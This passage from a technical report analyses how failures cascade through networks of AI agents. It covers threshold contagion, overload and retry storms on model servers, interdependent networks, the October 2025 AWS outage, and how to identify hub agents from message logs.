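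Watts found that power-law networks are less vulnerable to a random failure than random networks with the same average degree. Most nodes in a power-law network have few links, and they fail easily but have few neighbours to pass the failure to. The hubs, which could pass it to many, do not fail easily.

A hub that fails for another reason, such as an outside attack, is still a dangerous starting point for a cascade. Suppose the largest connected group of vulnerable nodes contains a share S of the network. According to Watts, a starting node with k links has a neighbour in that group with probability 1 − (1 − S)^k. If S is 1%, the probability is 4% for a node with four links and 33% for one with 40.

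*Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) likewise reports that cascades need fewer seeds when the seeds are the best-connected nodes. In modular networks, however, a cascade spread from one module to another only if there were enough links between them, and the number of links needed did not depend on which nodes were the seeds.

### The 25-agent team under a threshold rule

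With φ = 0.25, a worker fails if its supervisor fails, and the orchestrator fails if any of its four supervisors fails. A supervisor has six neighbours and fails only after two of them fail.

| Seed | Who fails next | Total failed |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | Nobody | 1 |
| The orchestrator | Nobody | 1 |
| One supervisor | Its five workers and the orchestrator | 7 |
| Two workers under one supervisor | The supervisor, its other three workers and the orchestrator | 7 |
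| Two supervisors | Their ten workers and the orchestrator | 13 |
| The orchestrator and one worker in each branch | Everyone else | 25 |

The result is very sensitive to φ. If φ were 1/6 or less, one failed neighbour would make a supervisor fail, and any single failure would spread to the whole team. Just above 1/6, a failed worker or orchestrator causes no other failures.

This rule gives every neighbour the same weight, so a supervisor with five workers treats an instruction from the orchestrator as one of six opinions and ignores it if the workers are behaving normally. Under the rule, a failure seeded at the orchestrator is therefore as harmless as one seeded at a worker. That is wrong for agents that follow their orchestrator's instructions, and it conflicts with the experiments on managers and workers in *From Spark to Fire*.

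Harris and Topaz, who developed their model for human institutions such as banks and police departments, let each neighbour have a different weight. A node fails when the combined weight of its failed neighbours reaches its threshold. They proved that no group of k initial failures can spread if, for every node, the k heaviest neighbours together weigh less than that node's threshold. If a node's k heaviest neighbours do reach its threshold, it will fail when those neighbours are the initial failures.

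Suppose that each supervisor in the team gives the orchestrator a weight of 0.5 and each worker a weight of 0.1, and that every agent has a threshold of 0.25. A failed orchestrator now makes all four supervisors fail, and they make all the workers fail. A failed supervisor has the same effect if the orchestrator still gives each supervisor a weight of 0.25, because it makes the orchestrator fail first. If the orchestrator checks its supervisors' results more critically, so that it fails only after two supervisors have failed, the damage stops at one supervisor and five workers, or six failures instead of 25.

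No choice of weights makes such a team both useful and entirely safe, because a worker that follows its supervisor's instructions will also follow bad ones unless it can recognise them. Harris and Topaz prove more generally that an institution can coordinate its members safely only if the influence this requires stays below the level that would topple its most vulnerable member.

### What happens to cascades when the hubs are gone

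Removing hubs lowers the spectral radius, which makes a simple contagion less likely to grow. Without its orchestrator, the 25-agent team splits into four stars, and the ratio β/δ needed for growth rises from 0.33 to 0.45. In a threshold contagion, however, hubs can block the failure, so removing them can help it spread.

Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, tested this on power-law networks of 2,000 nodes with an average degree of about 4. He deleted the best-connected 10% of the nodes and compared cascades starting from one random node before and after the deletion, with φ = 0.22. The average cascade grew from 0.86% of the network to 23.1%, and the number of trials in which a cascade reached more than 10% of the nodes rose from 0 to 377 out of 1,000. The network also became easier to break up, as the share of links it needed to stay connected rose from about 17% to about 78%.

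Watts's condition accounts for the change. At φ = 0.22, nodes with up to four links are vulnerable, and the sum in the condition is 0.85 for the intact network, too low for a large cascade. Cachero calculates that the sum rises to about 1.2 after the deletion. The deletion removes the hubs, which had absorbed failures, and the remaining nodes lose their links to them. A node that drops from five links to four becomes vulnerable, because each remaining neighbour is now a larger share of its neighbours.

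A second experiment separated the effect of the hubs' resistance from that of their links. Cachero kept every node and link in place but let a single failed neighbour cause a hub to fail.

| Treatment of the hubs, φ = 0.22 elsewhere | Average cascade, 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Same threshold as other nodes | 0.28% |
| Threshold raised to 0.5 | 0.26% |
| Deleted | 18.7% |
| Toppled by one failed neighbour | 96.5% |

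Hubs that fail easily are far worse than no hubs, because they pass the failure to all their neighbours. Making hubs more resistant than other nodes brought almost no benefit, because they already stopped nearly every cascade at φ = 0.22.

Deleting hubs made cascades larger only in a narrow range of thresholds, from just above 0.20 to about 0.25. At φ = 0.10, large cascades were already common before the deletion, and deleting the hubs cut their average size from 90% of the network to 43% by removing links. Above 0.25, cascades stayed below 0.5% of the network with or without hubs. The effect was much weaker in five real networks, including a file-sharing network and a company's email. Even at the worst threshold for each, deleting the hubs raised the average cascade from less than 0.1% of the nodes to between about 1% and 6%.

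The sparsest networks that Cachero tested were trees, like the 25-agent hierarchy, and in these the deletion usually did not make cascades worse. With 10% of the nodes deleted, cascades grew in only two of ten such networks. The effect can still occur on a small scale in the 25-agent hierarchy. At φ = 0.2, a supervisor with six neighbours withstands the failure of one worker. Removing the orchestrator leaves the supervisor with five neighbours, so one failed worker is enough to make it fail, and the other four workers in its branch then fail too. The cascade ends there because no link leads to the other branches.

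## Failures that spread through overload and mutual dependence

A failure can spread through overload or dependence even when no agent passes on a wrong message. When a node stops, its work may move to other nodes, which then fail under the extra load. Nodes that depend on the lost node may also stop, however little work they have.

### Overload after the loss of one node

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled overload in networks that carry traffic. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic per time step along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Because spare capacity costs money, Motter and Lai assumed that each node j can handle only a fixed multiple of its normal load L_j:

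C_j = (1 + α)·L_j.

With α = 0.2, every node can carry 20% more than usual.

The cascade starts when one node is removed. Traffic that used to pass through it takes the next shortest route, which raises the load on some other nodes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until every remaining node can carry its load. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, explains that the next node to fail may be far from the last one, because the traffic may take a long detour. A contagion, in contrast, spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

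Motter and Lai simulated this on power-law networks of about 5,000 nodes with an average degree of 2. At α = 0.2, removing a single node with a very high load shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even at α = 1, where every node has twice the capacity it normally needs, the largest connected piece shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little damage, since most nodes carry little traffic.

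Networks with evenly spread loads were much less prone to cascades. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even at α = 0.05. In a power-law network with the same α and about the same average degree, losing one key node could shrink the largest piece to less than 10% of its original size.

The dangerous nodes are those that carry the most traffic, which are not necessarily those with the most connections. In a 4,941-node map of the western United States power grid, the nodes have fairly similar numbers of connections but uneven loads. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even at α = 1, while removing one of the best-connected nodes caused no large cascade. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared a map of the Internet with randomly rewired copies and found that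 the rest of the wiring also matters. The copies that kept only the number of nodes and the average degree best withstood the loss of the most loaded node, and copies that kept more of the original structure did progressively worse.

In the 25-agent hierarchy, 216 of the paths between other agents pass through the orchestrator and 105 pass through each supervisor, although each supervisor has more links. Losing the orchestrator still causes no overload in this model. This kind of cascade requires backup routes, and the hierarchy is a tree, so the traffic stops instead of shifting to other agents.

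### Three orchestrators that share the work

Suppose a larger system has three orchestrators, each handling 100 tasks an hour, and any of them can take over another's tasks. If one stops, the other two receive 150 tasks an hour each. With α = 0.2 they can handle only 120, so both fail and all work stops. They need an α of at least 0.5. In general, when one of n equally loaded orchestrators stops, the rest can take over its tasks if α is at least 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten orchestrators.

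Dividing the same work unevenly makes the network more fragile. Both arrangements in the table have an α of 0.6, so each has a total capacity of 480 tasks an hour. In both, the survivors split the lost orchestrator's work equally.

| Normal loads | Orchestrator lost | New loads of the other two | Their capacities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | Any | 150 and 150 | 160 and 160 | Both survive |
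| 200, 50, 50 | A small one | 225 and 75 | 320 and 80 | Both survive |
| 200, 50, 50 | The large one | 150 and 150 | 80 and 80 | Both fail |

Each small orchestrator would need a capacity of 150 tasks an hour, three times its normal load, to survive the loss of the large one.

In the model, an overloaded node fails completely. A real orchestrator could instead refuse the excess work, and the two small ones would then still complete 160 tasks an hour between them. But total failure is realistic for software that crashes under load. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers, describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because most servers are down and each one that restarts is immediately overloaded. If only 10% of the servers are healthy,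 the traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

### Retries, rate limits and queues

Software usually retries a failed request to a server. This helps when the fault is brief, but when the server is already full, retries add load, and the resulting growth in rejected requests is called a retry storm. In an example from Google's chapter, a server that accepts 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later along with the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, then 300, and so on.

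Retries multiply when several layers of a system make them. In an example from the IEEE Computer Society, each caller in a chain of four services retries twice, so the last service can receive 27 times its normal traffic. The 25-agent hierarchy has the same number of layers. If the orchestrator issues a task three times, a supervisor assigns the subtask three times each time, and a worker tries a broken tool three times per assignment, the tool receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If all twenty workers do this, it receives 540 calls instead of 20.

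A retry storm can outlast its cause. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Clients retried every four steps until they got an answer. A small surge caused a brief slowdown, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

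With their numbers, the danger begins at a queue of roughly 140 requests, which is what the server handles in four steps. If the surge leaves a shorter queue, clients get their answers before they retry, and the queue shrinks by five requests per step. If the queue is longer, clients send every new request at least twice, so the 30 new requests per step become 60 or more, far above the server's capacity.

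Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, observed the same behaviour in a real language-model server. They ran three small open models on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with one graphics processor. Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, and four attempts per call raise a load of 0.6 times capacity to 2.4. Without retries, all three models recovered within the twelve minutes after the surge, but with retries, none of the calls that arrived in that period got an answer in time.

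Here too, recovery depended on the length of the queue. A surge of 1.5 times capacity left about 54 seconds of work, well below the 120-second limit, and all three models recovered despite the retries. The larger surge left about 182 seconds of work, above the limit. A surge between these two left 107 seconds, and two of the three models recovered.

Cancelling calls whose clients had given up did not restore service in any run with retries on. The retries typically waited in the queue until less than half a second before their own 120-second deadline, so they were cancelled too. Capping retries restored service but left about half of the calls from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call restored service and answered every call, though some of the answers were late. The calls were synthetic and all clients had the same deadline, so the exact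 limits will differ elsewhere.

Agents can also overload a server without retrying. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model at each step, and the server caches the earlier part to avoid recomputing it. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded agent sessions on such a server and doubled the rate of new sessions for ten minutes. The cache could no longer hold all the open conversations, so the server recomputed them. This slowed every session, so sessions stayed open longer and took up still more of the cache. In the hour after the surge, the server completed useful work at a rate of 17 sessions an hour, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. After a similar surge, ending the leftover sessions restored service within two minutes.

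Before the surge, this server was using only a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, so an operator watching that figure would have seen plenty of spare capacity.

Rate limits protect a server by refusing calls above a fixed number per minute, but when agents share a limit, one agent can use up calls that the others need. Suppose the twenty workers share 60 calls a minute and each normally makes two. If one worker gets stuck in a loop and makes 30, total demand rises to 68, and the server starts refusing calls from workers that have done nothing unusual. A faulty limit can also stop work when there is no overload. GitHub (2026) reported that a bug in its rate limits on April 9 delayed about 84% of requests to start a session with its coding agent. Waits reached 54 minutes, compared with a normal 15 to 40 seconds.

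In August, GitHub had an outage of more than seven hours, which GitHub (2026) traced to a traffic peak that overloaded the machines distributing requests in one data centre. A bug in the code editor VS Code then caused retries that raised traffic to the service issuing login tokens for GitHub's AI assistant from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000, according to company figures quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026). The retry loop was in ordinary software and did not depend on an AI agent deciding to try again.

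### Two networks that need each other

In 2003, a blackout hit Italy, where power stations relied on a communication network for control and that network relied on the stations for electricity. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), this blackout prompted the best-known model of mutual dependence, which Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues presented in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). The model has two networks of equal size, A and B, and pairs each node in A with one in B. A node can work only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

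Suppose that a fraction f of the nodes in A fails at random. Their partners in B fail with them. The failures then alternate between the networks:

1. Some of the surviving nodes in A are no longer connected to A's giant component, so they stop, and their partners in B stop too.
2. These losses cut other nodes off from B's giant component. Those nodes stop, along with their partners in A.
3. The new losses break up A further, and the rounds continue until a round causes no more failures or nothing is left.

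The two networks are wired differently, so a well-connected node in A may have a partner in B that is easy to cut off.

For random networks, one short equation shows why the collapse is sudden. Let P be the share of nodes that still work at the end. In a single network, a node works if it escapes the initial loss and has at least one link to the giant component. The chance that it has no such link is e^(−⟨k⟩P), so

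P = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−⟨k⟩P)).

In the coupled networks, the node needs such a link in A and its partner needs one in B. If both networks have the same average degree, the second factor is squared:

P = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−⟨k⟩P))².

When P is small, the factor in brackets is close to ⟨k⟩P. Both sides of the single network's equation are then proportional to P, so the giant component can shrink smoothly to nothing. In the coupled equation, the right-hand side is proportional to P², which is much smaller than P. No small giant component can satisfy that equation, so the networks either keep a large working part or lose everything.

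Buldyrev and colleagues found that two coupled random networks with the same average degree ⟨k⟩ collapse when the fraction of nodes surviving the initial failure falls below 2.4554/⟨k⟩. At an average degree of 4, this threshold is 61%, so the pair can lose only about 39% of its nodes, while a single such network can lose up to 75%. Just above the coupled threshold, 31% of all nodes still work after the cascade. The equations give a final working share of 37% after an initial loss of 38%, and zero after a loss of 40%.

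The collapse is sudden as the initial loss increases, but it can take many rounds. The same equations give this course after a loss of 40%:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes still working | 53% | 43% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 18% | 11% | 0% |

Around the eighth round, only about 1.5% of the nodes fail per round, and the cascade seems to be dying out. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025) explain in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* that at the threshold each failure causes one more on average. A cascade close to the threshold can therefore continue for a long time at an almost constant speed.

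Mutual dependence also reverses the advantage that hubs give a single network against random loss. A hub in network A may have a partner in network B with only one or two links, and the hub fails when that partner is disconnected. At the same average degree, a network with large hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easily cut off. In simulations with an average degree of 4, coupled power-law networks collapsed after smaller random losses than coupled random networks.

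Here too, the threshold is sharp only in large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the range of losses over which the outcome depends on chance narrows in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes. That factor is 0.2 for 25 nodes, so a small team has no definite breaking point. How the partners are matched can matter more. Suppose every agent in two 25-agent hierarchies needs a partner in the other team. If a lost worker's partner is also a worker, only those two agents stop. If the partner is a supervisor, its five workers lose contact with their orchestrator, and their five partners in the first team stop as well. At least twelve agents then fail, and more follow if one of those five partners is a supervisor.

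The model allows no substitutes, whereas an agent can often turn to another supervisor or tool. Dependence between AI agents and the services they use also tends to run one way, since agents stop when their model server stops but the server can run without them. One-way dependence can cause a large outage (discussed later under shared memories, tools and models), but failures don't pass back and forth between agents and servers. They would if agents also kept the servers running, for instance by restarting them and assigning their capacity.

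### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted services including Snapchat and Duolingo, as DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) reported. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives enough detail to distinguish the effects of overload from those of mutual dependence. DynamoDB is the company's database service, and EC2 rents out virtual servers.

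| Pacific time | What happened | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and erased DynamoDB's network address | Initial defect |
| 11:48 pm to 2:25 am | Services that needed DynamoDB failed, and the system managing EC2's physical servers lost its registrations of them | Dependence |
| 2:25 to 5:28 am | That system tried to register all the servers again, but the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue | Overload |
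| 6:21 to 10:36 am | The system that connects new virtual servers to the network fell behind on its backlog | Overload |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Health checks failed on servers that had no network connection yet, and automatic safeguards removed working capacity | Dependence, then overload |

The engineers restored DynamoDB's address after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve hours. The registration system had entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse", a retry storm inside a single service. The engineers ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting machines, which cleared the queues. In the last stage, servers alternated between failing and passing their health checks, which overloaded the checking system. The engineers switched off the automatic removal of servers so that the healthy ones could return to service.

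The dependence in this outage was mostly one-way. EC2 needed DynamoDB, but DynamoDB did not fail again when EC2 was impaired, so the outage does not confirm the alternating collapse in Buldyrev's model. Dependence did create a backlog that then caused overload, a sequence that neither model includes.

AWS attributes the outage to conventional automation and describes no role for AI agents. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro accepts that the failure did not start with AI but argues that agents managing infrastructure will produce more like it. In his hypothetical example, one agent moves jobs from a full queue to a second queue while another moves them back. Vaccaro cites no recorded case of this, and he runs a business that sells monitoring for such systems.

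## What "robust yet fragile" means and when hubs are the weak point

During the AWS outage, safeguards meant to remove faulty servers also removed working capacity. Engineers and physicists call a system "robust yet fragile" if it copes well with some disturbances and badly with others, but they use the phrase for two different properties. One is a property of networks that depend on hubs, while the other comes from careful design and can occur in a system without hubs.

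Albert and colleagues described the first property, that a power-law network holds together when it loses random nodes but breaks up when it loses its best-connected ones. They suggested that this tolerance of random losses explains why global Internet outages are rare even though individual routers often fail. Random networks can also survive large random losses, so their claim that only power-law networks have this tolerance goes too far.

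### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes the second property and illustrates it with a model forest. The title is their term for what happens when design or evolution tunes a system to perform well under expected disturbances. Such a system becomes very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

The forest is a 32-by-32 grid of sites, each empty or holding one tree. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree it can reach through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

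If the trees stand at random, planting more of them eventually lowers the yield. Once they cover about 59% of the sites, a giant component of trees appears, and a single spark can burn most of the forest. Let ρ be the share of sites with trees and P the share of sites in the giant component. In a very large forest, a spark hits that component with probability P and then burns a share P of the sites, so the yield is ρ − P². At a density of 80%, nearly every tree is in the component, and the yield is about 0.8 − 0.8², or 16%.

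A planner who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of sites empty as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used an algorithm that added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 90%. The firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were frequent, so the compartments of trees between them were smaller there than where sparks were rare.

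A simpler example shows the drawback of this design. Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, 90% of sparks land among 100 of them, and every fire burns the whole compartment it starts in.

| Firebreak | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 trees | 1,000 trees |
| Through the middle | 500 | 500 |
| Around the 100 trees at risk | 180 | 820 |

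The firebreak design that works best for the expected pattern of sparks does worse than simply dividing the forest in half if the pattern changes. A single gap in that design's firebreak raises its average loss to 1,000 trees under either pattern.

No site has more than four neighbours, so hubs do not cause this fragility, and protecting the best-connected sites would not remove it. A planner can reduce it by planting fewer trees and accepting a lower yield. Fire sizes still follow a power law, so a power law in a record of failures is not evidence of hubs. Carlson and Doyle did not intend the forest as a realistic model of any particular system. They saw the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router or a line but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

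### The argument against hubs

The claim that hubs are a network's weak point rests on four premises:

1. A few nodes have far more links than the others.
2. Those nodes hold the network together.
3. An attacker can find and disable them.
4. The system works only as long as its nodes stay connected.

If all four are true, an attacker can stop the system by removing a few nodes. Albert and colleagues studied maps of the Internet and the web, which provide evidence about the first two. They assumed the other two, since their attacker knows how many links each node has and they measured damage by lost connections.

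### How often degrees follow a power law

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the first premise in its strictest form on 928 data sets from biology, technology, social life and other fields. They turned each data set into one or more simple networks and fitted a power law to the degrees above the cut-off that gave the best fit.

| Evidence for a power law | All data sets | Social | Technological |
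|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct or indirect | 49% | 50% | 8% |
| Weakest: a power law is statistically plausible | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Strong: it also covers at least 50 nodes, has an exponent between 2 and 3 and fits no worse than the alternatives | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Strongest: the same holds for at least 90% of the networks in the data set | 4% | 0% | 1% |

Each of the last three rows includes the rows below it, and the table omits data sets with only indirect evidence. Fungal networks made up 28% of the data, and none showed any evidence of a power law. Leaving them out raises the share with the strongest evidence only from 4% to 5%.

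A network that fails these tests may still have large hubs. The log-normal distribution, which also allows a few very high degrees, fitted better than a power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, with no clear difference in the rest. However, the exponential distribution, which makes very high degrees extremely rare, also fitted better than a power law in 41% of data sets and worse in 33%. Many of these networks therefore probably lack hubs as extreme as those in the theory.

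In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) objected to requiring a pure power law, because real data are noisy and even preferential attachment, the best-known source of power-law networks, does not produce one. They required only that the distribution approach a power law at the highest degrees, and they accepted any exponent up to 5 if three different estimates agreed. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 had power-law degrees. The limit of 5, which they acknowledged was arbitrary, allows exponents above 3, for which the theory no longer predicts that a network can survive almost any random loss.

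*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) traces the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers apply the term to a network whose degrees would approach a power law if it kept growing, and others to a network whose existing data fit a power law. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) defends the first view by comparing networks with smaller random samples of themselves. It concludes that many change with size as a scale-free network should.

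Small choices in the fitting can also change the exponent. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted the degree data used by Broido and Clauset. In 9.9% of the fits, the exponent could be above or below 3, depending only on how many of the nodes tied at the cut-off were included.

An operator can assess a particular network without settling any of this. The formula for random loss uses κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which anyone can calculate from the list of degrees without fitting a curve. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that highly connected central hubs require only widely varying degrees, not a power law. But an operator can't tell from the degrees alone whether a network's hubs are central.

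### Hubs at the core and hubs at the edge

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) presents four small networks with the same set of degrees (links per router) and compares two in detail. In one, the best-connected routers link to each other and form the core. The other imitates Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, in which fast links join routers in 11 cities. In this second network, routers with many links are only at the edge, where they collect traffic from local users.

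Hardware limits and the cost of links favour the second layout. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so the more links it has, the less each one can carry. Long-distance links are expensive, so network companies merge local traffic at the edge and send it across the country over a few fast links.

With the same router limits and demand model, the network with its hubs at the edge could carry 576 gigabits per second, while the one with its hubs at the core could carry only 4.9, because its hubs reached capacity and left the other routers mostly idle.

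Doyle and colleagues then repeatedly deleted the router whose loss did the most damage, rerouting the traffic each time. The network with its hubs at the core was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would predict. The other network held up well. Its most critical routers were in the core and had few links, and losing one of its hubs cut off only local users with slow connections. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than the first network did when intact.

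To measure how closely hubs are linked to other hubs, Doyle and colleagues multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link and added up the products:

s = Σ d_i·d_j, summed over all links between nodes i and j.

They divided s by the highest value possible for a network with the same node degrees. The network with its hubs at the core scored 1.0, the one typical of preferential attachment 0.61, and the one modelled on Abilene 0.34. Random wiring almost never produces such a low score, so a theory that averages over randomly wired networks misses designs like Abilene's. A low score does not guarantee a good design, though, as the fourth network, built along a chain of nodes, scored 0.33 and performed badly.

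The comparison shows that a skewed degree distribution alone does not make hubs critical, but it does not rule out critical hubs in other networks. It used toy networks, and its hardware limits apply to single routers. In the Internet map that broke up after losing 3% of its nodes, each node could contain many routers. On a similar map, Ding and colleagues found that the real layout was more vulnerable to overload than random wiring with the same degrees.

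### Finding and disabling the hubs

The third premise may not require a very capable attacker, because removing the nodes with the most connections already does great damage to many large networks. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose loss breaks up a network is a hard computational problem. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* notes that testing every combination of nodes in a 50-node network would take about 10^15 trials. This difficulty protects large networks only against a perfect attack, and it does not protect small teams. An ordinary computer could test all of the roughly 34 million combinations in the 25-agent hierarchy, provided that the attacker knows how the team is connected.

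The effort needed to disable hubs can be a greater obstacle to an attacker. Hubs are attractive targets if every node takes the same effort to disable. But if the effort is proportional to a node's number of links, removing the best-connected 1% of nodes in a power-law network with an exponent of 2.5 takes about 22% of the effort needed to remove the whole network.

A critical node can also fail without an attacker, as in the AWS outage. If each agent in the 25-agent hierarchy independently stops on 1% of days, the team will lose its orchestrator on three or four days a year. Robustness to random loss means that most failures do little harm, but harmful ones can still happen.

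### Whether staying connected is enough

Percolation theory treats connectivity as the minimum a system needs to work, but researchers disagree on when a network has lost it. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, studies have counted a network as broken when its largest connected piece falls to 1%, 10%, 18% or 80% of the original size, depending on the application.

A network can also stay connected but work badly. Both networks that Doyle and colleagues compared were fully connected, yet one carried over a hundred times as much traffic as the other. When the 25-agent hierarchy loses its orchestrator, the groups that remain are still connected internally, but they are idle. In the forest, fire spreads through the connections between trees, and the firebreaks work by cutting those connections.

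Doyle and colleagues conclude that the Internet's main fragility is to parts that keep running and abuse its rules for passing on data, as worms, spam and floods of fake requests do. Those rules allow for parts that disappear, since traffic is rerouted around them, but they leave the Internet extremely vulnerable to abuse. This is fragility in Carlson and Doyle's sense, because the design protects against lost parts but not hostile ones, which is also why a corrupted hub is dangerous.

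### Which premises the argument can do without

Four ways of connecting 25 agents show how little the argument depends on degrees. All four start with 300 connected pairs.

| Layout | Most damaging single loss | Degree of that agent | Highest degree in the team | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator and 24 workers | The orchestrator | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| The 25-agent hierarchy | The orchestrator | 4 | 6 | 60 |
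| Two groups of 12, each fully linked, joined only by an agent with two links to each group | The joining agent | 4 | 12 | 132 |
| Two orchestrators, each linked to all 23 workers | Any agent | 2 or 23 | 23 | 276 |

A network can depend on a single agent without having a power-law degree distribution. The star in the first row has only two different degrees, 24 and 1, and it fails completely when it loses its centre. Heavily skewed degrees aren't necessary either, since the agent that joins the two groups is a weak point despite having fewer links than any other agent in its team. Skewed degrees also don't guarantee that losing one hub will break the network. The team with two orchestrators has two extreme hubs but can lose either one, as long as the other can carry the full load and does not fail for the same reason.

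The argument also does not require an attacker, because accidents can disable a critical node. It applies even if the system's task needs only certain routes to stay connected, not the whole network. It does require the second premise, but "hub" must then mean a node that carries the traffic, not one with many links. Some node has to provide something that the others need and that nothing else can replace in time. Whether a network of AI agents contains such a node depends on how developers build it, and counting links may not reveal the node. In the example of two groups joined by one agent, an operator who protected agents in order of degree would reach the joining agent last.

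## Which nodes are the hubs in a network of AI agents

An agent can be a hub in three ways. A contact hub exchanges messages with many other agents. A traffic hub lies on many of the routes between other agents. An authority hub produces output that many others act on without checking. In a team of one orchestrator and 24 workers, the orchestrator is all three, but in other layouts different agents can fill these roles.

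### Contacts, traffic and authority

Degree measures contacts. The usual measure of traffic is betweenness, which is a node's load in Motter and Lai's model as a share of all pairs. For a pair of nodes s and t, let σ_st be the number of shortest paths between them and σ_st(v) the number that pass through node v. In a network of n nodes, the betweenness of v is

C_B(v) = [2 / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] · Σ σ_st(v)/σ_st, summed over all pairs of other nodes s and t.

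The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so the result ranges from 0, when v lies on no route, to 1, when v lies on every route. For the orchestrator of the 25-agent hierarchy, the result is 216/276.

Authority depends on what agents do with a message, so a diagram of links cannot show it. One simple measure of a node's authority is the number of agents that act on its output without checking it, either directly or through other agents that also do not check. Suppose agents in the hierarchy follow instructions from above without question but check every result from below.

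| Role | Degree | Betweenness | Agents that act on its output unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 4 | 78% | 24 |
| Supervisor | 6 | 38% | 5 |
| Worker | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The supervisors are the hubs for contacts, and the orchestrator is the main hub for traffic and authority. Counting only direct recipients would wrongly rank the supervisors first for authority, because each supervisor has five and the orchestrator has four.

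An agent's authority can change even if every link stays the same. If one supervisor checks the instructions it receives, the orchestrator's score falls from 24 to 18. If no agent checks the results it receives from below, an error by any worker can reach the whole team, so all 25 agents score 24. Shared memories and tool servers can also be hubs in all three senses (discussed later).

### Building the graph from message logs

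Message logs show which links the agents used, out of those the designer allowed in the organisation chart. Turning logs into a graph takes several decisions, and each can change which nodes look like hubs.

The first decision is what to count as a node. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' agent systems, treats agents, tools and documents as nodes, and records the time, channel and step of each interaction. If one agent edits a document and another reads it, a graph of agents alone would not show the connection between them.

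The definition of a link matters even more. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) built two networks from the same Moltbook data. One linked agents that had posted in the same community, and 62% of all possible pairs had a link, largely because so many agents used one general community. The other linked agents that had commented on each other's posts, and only 0.055% of the possible one-way links existed.

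Studies also differ in the direction they give links. In *MOC* (2026), a link from i to j means that information flows from i to j. The Moltbook studies draw the link from a commenter to the author of the post. The commenter has presumably read the post, so a false claim in it would spread from author to commenter, opposite to the link's direction. An agent's in-degree in these networks therefore counts the agents that reacted to it, not the sources that could mislead it.

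Ignoring the direction of links can greatly overstate how far something can spread. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 39,924 Moltbook users. They found that 99.9% of users belonged to one connected group when links were treated as two-way, but only 33.5% belonged to the largest group whose members could all reach each other by following the links in their actual direction.

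Weights record how often agents use a link. If an agent has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim each time it hears it, ten messages raise the chance to 40%. An unweighted graph doesn't distinguish a link that carries one message from a link that carries ten. The weighted counterpart of degree, called strength, is the total number of messages on all of a node's links.

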